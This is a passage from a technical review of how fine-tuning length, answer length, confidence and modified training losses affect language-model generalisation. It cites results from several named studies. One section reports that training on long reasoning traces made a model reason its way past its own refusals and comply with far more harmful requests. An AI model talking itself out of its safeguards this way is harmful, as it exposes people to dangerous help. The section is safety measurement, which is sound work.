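|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 66.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Average length of a science answer, in tokens | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 9,000 |

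After a quarter of an epoch, the model was much worse than the base model on every task in the table except competition mathematics. It then recovered, and by eight epochs it was better on all four tasks. Most of the improvement had come by the sixth epoch.

Unfinished answers probably contribute a lot to the dip too. Science answers averaged 23,300 tokens and the limit was 32,768, so many must have reached the limit or come close. In one example, an early checkpoint used all its tokens on a geometry problem without giving an answer. Ren and colleagues treat long answers as a sign that the model is imitating the look of careful reasoning before it can reason well. That may be right, but they don't report accuracy among finished answers, which would help distinguish poor reasoning from a failure to stop.

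Stopping SFT on mathematics early can wrongly suggest that it damages other skills. In a separate run with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a fifth of the usual rate, the model scored 34.4% on programming and 40.5% on instruction following after one epoch, both below the base model. Even a two-epoch run at that rate reached only 41.6% on instruction following.

Ren and colleagues also compared repetition with variety, using 640 updates and the same batch size in both cases. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on science and 51.7% on programming, while one pass over 20,000 examples gave 46.8% and 45.4%. The result agrees with the other study's, though it comes from a different model and includes a programming test that the training data didn't cover. Eight passes over all 20,000 examples scored higher still, at 63.3% and 55.1%, but meant processing eight times as many examples in total.

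### When longer training stops helping

Ren and colleagues ran four training schedules on the same model and data to find out when training becomes excessive. The learning rate decayed over the run in two schedules, as is usual, and stayed constant after a warm-up in the other two. The figures are from the end of a single run of each schedule.

| Schedule | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Instruction following |
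|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 epochs, $5\times10^{-5}$, decaying | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 16 epochs, $5\times10^{-5}$, decaying | 68.7% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| 16 epochs, $5\times10^{-5}$, constant | 64.7% | 54.7% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| 16 epochs, $10^{-4}$, constant | 37.0% | 30.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

The effect of doubling the number of epochs depended on the learning rate. It did little harm when the rate decayed. With the highest constant rate, scores on programming and instruction following ended below the base model's, and even the competition mathematics score fell far below its peak of 56.7% in that run.

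The worst run declined unevenly. After 12 epochs, its science answers averaged 23,700 tokens and its accuracy was 42.3%. Two epochs later, the answers averaged 10,100 tokens and accuracy was back to 57.2%. A permanent loss of knowledge can't explain such a quick recovery, so much of the damage at 12 epochs probably came from answers becoming overlong again.

Longer training also doesn't make up for poor data. The researchers paired the same mathematics questions with short solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps. Programming accuracy fell from 37.5% to 6.5% within half an epoch and recovered to only 20.4% after eight epochs. When the short solutions came from the ends of the verified long answers instead, programming accuracy did not collapse and finished at 40.3%.

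The subject of the training data mattered less than one might expect. Training on long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, raised accuracy to 53.0% in science and 41.7% in competition mathematics, compared with 48.3% and 17.0% for the short verified mathematics solutions. The long solutions seem to have taught the model general problem-solving steps, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back.

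The benefit also depended on the base model. After eight epochs on the long mathematics solutions, science accuracy had risen from 41.8% to 63.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model, from 37.5% to 48.5% for the 8-billion one, and from 14.6% to 37.9% for the 4-billion one. For the 1.7-billion model, it had fallen from 14.3% to 9.4%. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions, so the 9.4% suggests that most of the model's responses ended before giving an answer. The responses averaged 28,200 tokens, close to the limit. The same model scored 27.1% after training on the short verified solutions.

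The smallest model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, so Ren and colleagues are a little too harsh when they describe its gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks. But after eight epochs it still had not learned to finish long answers. More of the same training may not have helped, because its science answers had barely become shorter since the first epoch.

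The pattern was similar with other base models and with programming training data, though scores didn't always recover fully. Granite-4.1-8B's programming score fell from 7.8% to 0.2% and then rose to 43.8%, but its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3%.

### Safety and the comparison with reinforcement learning

The same training made the 14-billion-parameter model less safe. Ren and colleagues gave it 300 harmful requests and counted the answers that another model judged to comply fully. The rate was 20.0% for the base model, 53.7% after eight epochs on the long mathematics solutions, and 23.3% after training on the short versions. The long reasoning traces seem to be responsible for the difference, since both datasets had the same questions and final solutions. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the traces matters.

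The researchers suggest that training on long traces teaches a model to keep looking for ways past obstacles, including its own refusals. They found that the model reasoned its way into complying in 6.3% of answers before fine-tuning, 31.0% after training on short solutions and 67.3% after training on long ones. Across checkpoints of the long-solution run, this share rose and fell with the rate of harmful answers (a correlation of 0.98). However, the detector for such reasoning relies on fixed phrases, and the correlation doesn't establish the mechanism. Accuracy on unfamiliar subjects rose during the same run, so a single measure of the model's confidence probably couldn't predict both the accuracy gain and the change in harmful answers.

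Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model with GRPO, using the same questions and the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. It scored 66.0% on competition mathematics and 63.3% on science, while the better of two GRPO versions scored 19.7% and 51.2%. Results for instruction following and other general abilities were mixed. The researchers note that the comparison was uneven because they didn't match total computation and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward. SFT also had a larger model's solutions to copy. Still, the results show that SFT doesn't always generalise worse than reinforcement learning.

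### Two studies in which extra epochs hurt

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch, which let them control what each model had seen before fine-tuning. To test the effect of SFT length, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Accuracy on familiar kinds of mathematics rose until about eight epochs and then levelled off. On code reasoning, logic, tables and commonsense questions, accuracy peaked at two to four epochs and then declined.

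They call this over-specialisation, and found that more data didn't reliably prevent it. When they trained for a single epoch on 50,000 to 400,000 examples, accuracy on mathematics kept improving, but accuracy on the unfamiliar tests fluctuated and sometimes fell, even though the model saw each example only once.

The model was weak to begin with, solving 12.8% of the mathematics problems and 23.8% of the unfamiliar ones after one epoch. The unfamiliar score probably includes some lucky guesses, since one of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions. We therefore can't infer much from this result about how a strong model would respond to more epochs. Long SFT also left less room for improvement through reinforcement learning.

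In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with newer models and a stricter definition of unfamiliar inputs. They connected Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to networks that process DNA, gene activity or proteins. In the DNA task, the model had to name the disease to which a genetic variant contributes, and the unfamiliar test used networks of interacting molecules that were left out of training. In the gene-activity task, the model had to pick the best drug target among five genes, and one type of cancer was left out of training. In the protein task, it had to predict a protein's function, and two species were left out.

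On the DNA task, the smaller model's accuracy on familiar networks rose from about 68% after one epoch to 90% after 16. Its accuracy on unfamiliar networks peaked at around 73% after two to four epochs, then fell back to about 68% by epoch 32. The larger model behaved similarly. On the gene activity task, Fesser and colleagues report that performance on the held-out cancer fell roughly 18 percentage points from its peak. Both tasks had three runs per setting.

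The protein results are harder to interpret. Accuracy on the held-out species peaked early when the researchers added epochs, but rose and levelled off when they added examples and kept to one epoch. They conclude that more data is safer than more repetition. However, the epoch runs used 20,000 examples according to the main text, but a fifth of the data according to the appendix. If the main text is right, the longest run with added data was only as long as the shortest run with added epochs, so the comparison doesn't show which is better for the same amount of training. The appendix also describes keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which would make some of the long runs shorter than they appear. The researchers ran each setting only once.

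Other kinds of training helped more than extra SFT. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised accuracy on unfamiliar networks by about 5 points in the DNA task, and the larger model's score on held-out species by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the gain came in the first few epochs. When Fesser and colleagues divided eight epochs between the two methods, one to three epochs of SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results on unfamiliar inputs, at about 78% for DNA. Eight epochs of SFT alone gave about 71% for Qwen3-1.7B and 68% for a Gemma 4 model. (An epoch of reinforcement learning takes more computation, so the two weren't equally expensive.)

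A pass over general biology text before SFT also helped, particularly on unfamiliar inputs, where it raised the small DNA model's accuracy after SFT by about 20 points. Unlike repeating the SFT examples, this extra training adds knowledge that those examples may lack.

### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them is clean.

| Study | Starting model | Training answers | Less familiar tests | Effect of more epochs |
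|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopiczko and colleagues | Base models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | Several subjects, up to 10,000 tokens | New mathematics and science questions | Gains up to 8 or 16 epochs, then level or falling |
| Ren and colleagues | Base models, mainly 14 billion | Mathematics, up to 16,384 tokens | Programming, science, instructions, harmful requests | Dip, then gains that level off by about 6 epochs; safety worse |
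| Qi and colleagues | Trained from scratch, 1 billion | Ordinary mathematics solutions | Code, logic, tables, commonsense | Peak at 2 to 4 epochs, then decline |
| Fesser and colleagues | Qwen3 models with a reasoning mode, 1.7 and 4 billion | Biology, mostly under 1,024 tokens | New molecular networks, cancer type, species | Early peak, then decline |

Answer length is the most obvious possible explanation. A model trained on answers thousands of tokens long can improve a good deal by learning when to stop, and this improvement could hide any damage that extra epochs do elsewhere. If so, the damage would be visible after training on short answers. Results in an appendix to Ren and colleagues' paper provide a check. When the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the short verified solutions, its science accuracy rose from 44.4% after half an epoch to 48.3% after eight, and its instruction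 following rose from 66.8% to 71.7%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was nearly stable over the same period, going from 29.0% to 27.1% on science and from 39.6% to 40.6% on instruction following. Training on short answers removed the deep early dip but didn't produce a clear late decline.

Differences in what counts as unfamiliar don't fully explain the conflicting results either. Fesser and colleagues argue that new problems in mathematics and code keep the structure of the training problems, whereas a new disease or species can involve different mechanisms. This could explain their own result, but not why Qi and colleagues saw a decline on code and logic, which are close to the subjects where Ren and colleagues saw gains.

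Epochs are also a poor way to compare training length across studies, because the datasets differ in size. Counting repeats, eight epochs in the main experiment of Ren and colleagues cover about 164,000 examples, while four epochs in the study by Qi and colleagues cover 400,000. Four epochs on the DNA dataset, which has only 1,449 examples, cover fewer than 6,000. Learning rates are hard to compare too. The DNA runs and the main mathematics runs both used $5\times10^{-5}$, but the DNA runs made an update after every 8 examples instead of every 256 and trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

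The base model may matter most. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gained more, and the smallest model in Kopiczko and colleagues peaked first. The two studies with the clearest declines on unfamiliar inputs used models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the 4-billion-parameter model in Ren and colleagues was still improving on science at the end of eight epochs. Nobody has run the biology or *EvoLM* experiments on a model as strong as Qwen3-14B, so the effect of the base model remains a guess.

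Memorisation is a common explanation for the declines, but Kopiczko and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it explains them in general. After 32 epochs, Olmo3-7B ranked every training token first, yet its benchmark accuracy stayed level, so memorising the training answers is not enough to harm a model. It could still do harm when the training task is narrow. A model trained on about a thousand genetic variants can lower its loss by remembering which genes go with which diseases, and such shortcuts would fail on new networks. Fesser and colleagues scored only final answers and acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish reasoning from shortcuts.

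### What the studies show about confidence

Only Kopiczko and colleagues report entropy after supervised fine-tuning. As training continued up to 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B became more confident on held-out answers and more accurate on the benchmarks. This agrees with the model-level claim but isn't a fair test of it, because the less confident checkpoints were also worse at familiar kinds of mathematics.

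Lowering the one-epoch model's temperature until its entropy matches the 16-epoch model's would help test whether low confidence causes it to leave answers unfinished. If it still failed to finish them, low confidence would not be the cause. The study sampled every Olmo3-7B checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6, so the published results can't answer this question.

Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the 14-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models gave to each token in 11 long solutions from the training data, about 122,000 tokens, after eight epochs. This measure is related to confidence but is not entropy. The larger model gave a higher probability to 89.2% of the tokens. The average difference in log-probability was 0.25, which corresponds to a probability about 1.3 times as high. The gap was often large on words such as "therefore", "wait" and "alternatively", where a solution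 draws a conclusion or changes direction.

The model that generalised poorly also assigned lower probabilities to its own training answers, as we would expect if the suspicion about flat models were right. But the two models differ greatly in size, the sample is tiny, and all the text came from the training data. A low probability for the reference token also doesn't mean that the distribution was flat, since the small model may have assigned a high probability to a different token. Comparing checkpoints of one model from before and after the dip would be more informative.

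Qi and colleagues assessed their fine-tuned models by accuracy and reward-model scores, while Fesser and colleagues checked whether final answers were correct. Outputs normally become more peaked as SFT continues, so both groups' later checkpoints were probably more confident as well as worse on unfamiliar inputs. If so, they are counterexamples to the broad causal claim, but confirming this would require measuring the checkpoints' entropy.

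Kopiczko and colleagues recommend stopping once token accuracy on the training set approaches 100%. This works for Olmo3-7B, but Qwen3-4B performed best at 96.1% and was more than three points worse at 99.9%. Because the rule relies only on training text, it can't show a decline on a held-out disease or a rise in harmful answers. A developer who cares about those has to test for them at several checkpoints.

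## Experiments that change confidence through the training loss

Altering the loss gives researchers more control over confidence than training for longer does, because they can change how hard training pushes the model towards certainty while keeping the base model and dataset the same. Most of these experiments test whether confidence makes models robust by limiting it or by stopping alternative answers from disappearing. The altered models usually do as well or better on unfamiliar inputs, whereas they should do worse if confidence itself made models robust. But each new loss also changes something besides confidence, often how far the model moves from its starting point.

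### More confidence, fewer problems solved

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) found the sharpest conflict between confidence and performance in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and tested it on 500 others. The model had to answer without any working.

| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
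|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With more training, the model solved more problems when given one attempt but fewer when given many. The probability it assigned to its greedy answer rose throughout training, and by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were right. A 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, with pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2%.

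Chen and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME24, which they treat as out-of-distribution. Confidence grew there too, while pass@256 fell from 30.5% after one epoch to 15.2%, and pass@4k fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. The decline mostly shows that the model stopped guessing widely. Picking AIME answers at random from 0 to 999 would give a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@4k of about 98%, so the one-epoch model was not much better than random guessing with 256 attempts and was worse with 4,000. Pass@1 rose from 0.2% to 1.9%, a gain of only about half a problem out of 30.

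Easy training problems reduced performance on MATH the most. Chen and colleagues estimated how a training step on new problems of each difficulty would affect pass@256. Early in the first epoch, steps at every difficulty level improved it, but near the end of that epoch, steps on the easiest problems lowered it.

### When it pays to hedge

A model that always solves one of two problems and never the other solves 50% of them, however many attempts it gets. Chen and colleagues point out that a model that is much less accurate on a single attempt can solve more problems if it gets enough attempts. For example, a model that assigns probability 0.1 to the right answer on each problem and 0.9 to a wrong one solves 10% of problems on average with one attempt, 52% with seven, and nearly all of them with 50.

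To generalise this, rank a model's possible answers by probability. Let $\hat p_i$ be the probability the model gives to its $i$-th ranked answer, and $p_i$ the share of problems on which that answer is right. The expected pass@N is then

$$1-\sum_i p_i\,(1-\hat p_i)^N$$

With one attempt, the best policy is to put all the probability on the top answer. With more attempts, drawing the same wrong answer again is a waste. Chen and colleagues prove two bounds on the best top probability, $\hat p_1^*$, assuming that higher-ranked answers are at least as likely to be right. If the top $k$ answers include the right one on at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of problems, then

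$$\hat p_1^* \le 1-\frac{k-1}{(k-1)\,a+1}, \qquad a=\left(\frac{(k-1)\,p_1}{1-p_1-\epsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{N-1}}$$

The lower bound depends only on how often the top two answers are right:

$$\hat p_1^* \ge 1-\frac{(1-p_1+p_2)\,b}{1-p_1+p_2+p_2\,b}, \qquad b=\left(\frac{p_2}{p_1}\right)^{\frac{1}{N-1}}$$

Both bounds fall as $N$ grows. Suppose the top answer is right half the time and nine others share the remaining half equally. The best probability to assign to the top answer is 1 with one attempt, 0.89 with two, 0.21 with 16 and 0.11 with 256, which is nearly an even split among the ten answers.

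This argument supports hedging only where the model is unreliable. If the model's top answer to some kind of problem is always right, full confidence is still best for those problems. The argument also requires a way to recognise the right answer among the attempts, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program. Hedging doesn't help a user who sees only one answer.

### A loss that stops pushing

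Chen and colleagues turned the argument into a training loss. If $p$ is the model's probability for the whole demonstrated answer, the coverage loss is

$$-\ln\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$$

For $N=1$ this is the ordinary SFT loss. For larger $N$, its gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by

$$F=\frac{N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

With $N=256$, this factor is 0.88 when $p$ is 0.001, 0.21 when $p$ is 0.01, and practically zero when $p$ is 0.1. Training therefore stops raising an answer's probability once the model would probably find that answer in 256 attempts.

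Models trained this way were much less confident. For a given number of attempts, the best results came from a loss whose $N$ was close to that number.

The conflict was much milder when the models wrote out their reasoning. After five epochs, ordinary SFT had a pass@1 of 9.9% and a pass@64 of 60.9%, while the coverage loss gave 7.8% and 64.3%. Pass@64 under ordinary SFT had barely fallen from 61.7% at three epochs, and confidence had grown only slightly. The large declines may therefore result largely from training on answers without reasoning. In the reasoning experiment, the coverage method also skipped problems that the model already solved in more than about a tenth of its attempts, so the experiment changed more than confidence.

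Flatter outputs can also make long formal proofs harder to find. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and discouraged it from giving any step a probability much above $1/N_{\text{eff}}$. If $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 8 and each step has a probability of 1/8, the model produces a particular four-step proof about once in 4,096 attempts. Spreading probability this widely can help the model find short, unexpected proofs, but it is likely to miss long ones. No single setting improved the success rate on the main test by more than one percentage point over the ordinary loss. Pooling the attempts of five models with different settings gave a success rate of 62.2%, compared with 57.0% for the ordinary model with the same number of attempts.

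The MATH results are mixed evidence for the causal claim. Confidence and single-attempt accuracy rose together, as the claim would predict, and limiting confidence lowered single-attempt accuracy in the later epochs of the reasoning experiment. Limiting confidence helped only over many attempts, and scores on the one unfamiliar test were too close to guessing to be much evidence about robustness.

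### Limiting the size of each update

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrowed a safeguard from reinforcement learning. Their method, PSFT, saves a copy of the current model. For each demonstrated token, it then computes the ratio $r$ of the model's new probability to the saved copy's probability, and training maximises the average of

$$\min(r,\;1+\epsilon)$$

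The researchers usually set $\epsilon$ to 0.28. A token with a saved probability of 0.10 stops contributing to the update once it passes 0.128. After eight updates, training saves a new copy and the token can rise again. It would need about nine such rounds to reach 0.9.

This procedure limits how fast an unlikely token's probability can rise, but not how confident the model can eventually become. A token that already has a probability above 0.78 can't reach the limit, since 1.28 times 0.78 is about 1 and a probability can't exceed 1. The tokens that hit the limit most often were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark changes of direction in the long mathematical solutions the models trained on.

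PSFT avoided the sharp drop in entropy that ordinary SFT showed after each epoch. On seven tests outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 61.3% after PSFT and 57.9% after SFT, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 59.3% and 50.5%. PSFT's mathematics scores were about a point lower than SFT's. Much of its advantage on the other tests came from IFEval, the instruction-following test. Without IFEval, the gap shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.8 for Qwen and from 8.8 to 4.2 for Llama. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 88.5% on IFEval after PSFT and 50.6% after SFT.

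Zhu and colleagues ran several variants on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that help to explain the difference.

| Training | AIME24 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| SFT, usual learning rate | 22.1% | 63.1% | 54.4% |
| SFT, a quarter of that rate | 21.3% | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| PSFT | 19.4% | 67.2% | 73.0% |
| PSFT after a short period of SFT | 22.9% | 66.4% | 55.1% |
| PSFT with the saved copy never renewed | 13.0% | 66.6% | 76.5% |

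Lowering the learning rate of ordinary SFT closed 14.5 points of its 18.6-point gap with PSFT on IFEval and reduced its AIME24 score by less than a point. The 30-billion-parameter comparison doesn't include an SFT run with a lower learning rate, so smaller steps might explain much of that gap as well.

Entropy stayed steady during the PSFT phase in the version that began with ordinary SFT, but that version followed instructions about as badly as the SFT model, so stable entropy wasn't enough to protect that skill. The early SFT also affected the level at which entropy settled, so the two explanations aren't fully separate. When Zhu and colleagues removed the limit on $r$ in another run, entropy stayed higher than with the limit, but the results fluctuated a great deal.

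These results suggest that PSFT helps mainly by preventing large changes to the model. But adding a KL penalty to SFT, which discourages such changes more directly, failed. It scored 55.4% on IFEval and slightly below plain SFT on the average of unfamiliar tests. The penalty may have been too weak or may have restrained the wrong changes. Unfinished answers could also explain some of the drop in IFEval scores, since the models were trained on long solutions and the test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens.

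### Weighting tokens by their probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss for each demonstrated token by the model's current probability for that token, treating the multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient. This has the same gradient as maximising $p$ instead of $\ln p$. The push on the token's logit changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$:

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
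|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT mostly ignores tokens to which the model assigns low probability and reinforces those that are already more likely. The coverage loss does roughly the opposite, since it ignores answers that already have high probability. DFT therefore tests what happens when training sharpens the model's existing output distribution, which is close to the kind of training that the causal claim implies should help.

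In tests by Zhu and colleagues, DFT scored 10.7% on AIME24, 54.5% on TruthfulQA and 47.3% on IFEval, all below the model before fine-tuning. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reported mixed results on six tests outside mathematics, where DFT lost less performance than SFT on two Qwen models but did worse than SFT on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes the better retention on Qwen to underfitting, because DFT learned little mathematics.

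### Adding entropy, and choosing where

Adding a reward for entropy to the SFT loss could also keep a model's outputs flat. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning While Staying Curious*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The table compares the entropy reward with other losses, including GEM, which discourages overconfident distributions, and their own method, CurioSFT. The last column averages scores on two tests of advanced knowledge and reasoning and one of school science.

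| Training | Entropy (nats) | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 21.2% | 40.6% |
| SFT | 0.31 | 48.5% | 51.3% |
| SFT with entropy bonus | 0.36 | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 53.0% |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 51.5% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 53.7% |
| CurioSFT, same temperature for all tokens | 0.45 | 49.8% | 52.2% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 54.2% |

The entropy bonus slightly lowered both averages. A small bonus barely raised entropy, and a large one pushed some distributions so close to uniform that training became unstable. The bonus pushes the prediction for every token towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, even for names and numbers where only one token is right. When Wang and colleagues applied it only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, the average on other subjects rose to 52.3%, one point above plain SFT.

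CurioSFT chooses where to add entropy more gradually. It keeps a second, slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. At each token, it measures the teacher's entropy $H$ and sets a target increase of

$$\Delta = \frac{0.5}{1+e^{-2(H-1.2)}}$$

The increase is 0.05 nats when $H$ is 0.1, 0.25 when $H$ is 1.2, and 0.47 when $H$ is 2.5. The method then searches between 1.1 and 1.5 for the temperature that raises the teacher's entropy by this amount. Training adds a penalty to the usual SFT loss when the model's predictions differ from the softened teacher's. Since temperature preserves the ranking of tokens by probability, the teacher spreads probability over tokens that were already plausible under the model.

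The gains over SFT were 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 in other subjects. Using the same temperature for every token gave slightly more entropy but 2.0 points less accuracy on other subjects, so the amount of entropy alone can't explain the result. The teacher lags behind the model in training, so it may also help by slowing the model's movement. Replacing the teacher with the current model reduced the gain on other subjects from 2.9 points to 1.7. As in the PSFT study, though, a plain KL penalty towards the base model didn't help.

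The rest of the table fits poorly with the model-level claim. GEM's outputs had more than twice the entropy of DFT's, but the two methods scored within a point of each other in both columns. Ordinary SFT doubled the base model's entropy and made the model much more accurate, although the tuned model also writes a different kind of answer. PSFT gained only 0.2 points on other subjects, perhaps because none of these tests measures instruction following, where its advantage had been greatest.

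### Keeping the alternatives in order

*LP-SFT*, by a different group (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), was designed to protect alternative tokens without limiting confidence in the demonstrated one. At each position, the method takes the base model's ten most likely tokens and removes the demonstrated token if it is among them. It rescales the base model's probabilities for the remaining tokens to add up to one, does the same with the training model's probabilities for those tokens, and penalises the KL divergence between the two distributions.

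Suppose the base model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.4 and three alternatives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If training raises the demonstrated token to 0.94 and lowers the alternatives to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, there is no penalty, because the alternatives keep the same proportions relative to one another. If training instead lowers them to 0.058, 0.001 and 0.001, the penalty is about 1.05 nats, even though the demonstrated token still has a probability of 0.94.

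The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions and answers, and tested it on mathematics (MATH-500), programming (MBPP+) and general knowledge (MMLU).

| Training | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@16 | MBPP+ pass@1 | MBPP+ pass@10 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 89.4% | 69.6% | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| SFT | 45.2% | 81.0% | 60.3% | 80.6% | 79.1% |
| DFT | 40.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 68.4% | 77.9% |
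| GEM | 43.0% | 83.6% | 56.8% | 83.9% | 79.2% |
| LP-SFT | 54.7% | 87.6% | 68.0% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Every kind of fine-tuning made the model worse at mathematics and programming, so LP-SFT's advantage is that it did less damage. DFT gained little from extra attempts, as one would expect if it keeps giving the same answer. GEM gained more from them but was less accurate on the first attempt. Random sampling may have exaggerated that gap, because sampling, compared with always picking the most likely token, reduces accuracy more when the output probabilities are flatter.

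LP-SFT improved on SFT in both respects. On Qwen2.5-72B, it averaged 63.8% over nine measures, compared with 54.0% for SFT and 63.5% for the base model. Four of the nine measures allow several attempts, so the average partly reflects diversity itself. The advantage was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where ordinary SFT was still better at mathematics.

Wang and colleagues also measured how many alternative tokens the models lost when trained on UltraFeedback. Of the tokens to which the base model had given at least 5% probability, between 3.7% and 13.3% fell below 0.1% after SFT, about 70% after DFT, and less than 2% after LP-SFT. Losing most of the alternatives did far more harm to repeated attempts at mathematics than to recall of facts. DFT's MMLU score on the 14-billion-parameter model was only 1.2 points below SFT's.

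Another experiment, on Qwen3-4B, separates confidence from the preservation of alternatives unusually well. Three variants of the method compare the models' probabilities in ways that hold down the probability of the demonstrated token, which they would cap at 0.60 or 0.67 in an idealised three-way tie. These variants averaged between 56.8% and 57.5%, compared with 53.3% for SFT and 58.8% for the full method. Most of the gain over SFT remained with the cap in place, so it probably came from keeping the model's treatment of the alternatives close to the base model's. Removing the cap added 1.3 to 2.0 points. This is one of the few results here that favour letting confidence rise, though the variants also differ in how strongly they preserve the alternatives.

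The study also compared base and instruction-tuned models and found that near-even splits between two to five tokens generally became more common after tuning, which is a reason not to treat near-ties as unfinished learning. In one example, after writing "multiply both sides", a model gave "of" and "by" a probability of 0.5 each, and either word can continue the sentence correctly.

### Staying close to the base model

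If these methods work by limiting how far a model moves, a method that ignores the output distribution should work too. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests one. For each weight matrix $W_0$ in the original model, it finds the 768 strongest input and output directions, which form the columns of $V$ and $U$. It then adds a penalty for changing how the matrix connects them:

$$\lambda\,\lVert U^{\top}(W-W_0)\,V\rVert_F^2$$

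The weights can still change freely in other directions. The table gives average scores on six tests outside mathematics, after training on mathematics.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | Rotation-preserving SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 52.7% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.3% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 42.8% |

The gains over SFT are small, at 0.1 to 1.6 points, but mathematics also improved slightly. When the penalty covered every direction, Qwen2.5-7B kept almost all its skill on unfamiliar tests but learned hardly any mathematics. It scored 55.2% on a version of the unfamiliar tests with one answer per question, compared with 55.3% before training and 51.1% after SFT. Staying close to the base model also prevents improvements. On Llama, where training on mathematics could improve the other scores, penalizing every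 direction gave 41.1%, compared with 45.2% for the usual setting.

How far a model's internal representations move during fine-tuning doesn't fully explain its loss of accuracy on unfamiliar tests either. On Qwen2.5-3B, DFT tended to move the representations furthest from the original, yet it lost the least accuracy on these tests. The measure of movement was crude, based on average positions in a two-dimensional projection, and a large movement in some directions may not reduce accuracy.

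The paper's entropy plots are inconclusive. Differences between methods were modest and varied by model, and the plots average entropy over at most the first 128 tokens of each answer, which cover only the start of a long mathematical solution. The missing comparison of equally accurate checkpoints that differ in flatness should therefore also use checkpoints that have moved equally far from the base model, and measure entropy over full answers.

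## Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning. In several studies, the resulting models gave less varied answers, a sign of greater confidence, and held up better on unfamiliar inputs. The greater confidence may have made them more robust, but reinforcement learning also changes what a model learns from, which could explain the improvement instead. Reinforcement learning often helps less when SFT has already made a model very confident.

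### How group-based reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program scores the model's own answers, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of $g$ answers to each prompt. It then computes an advantage for each answer from its reward $r_i$, using a formula that *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* gives as

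$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_g)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, with a limit on how far each update can go. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 point each, the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

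This procedure tends to favour answers that are already common. In a simplified model where each whole answer has its own logit, the average update to an answer's logit is proportional to

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

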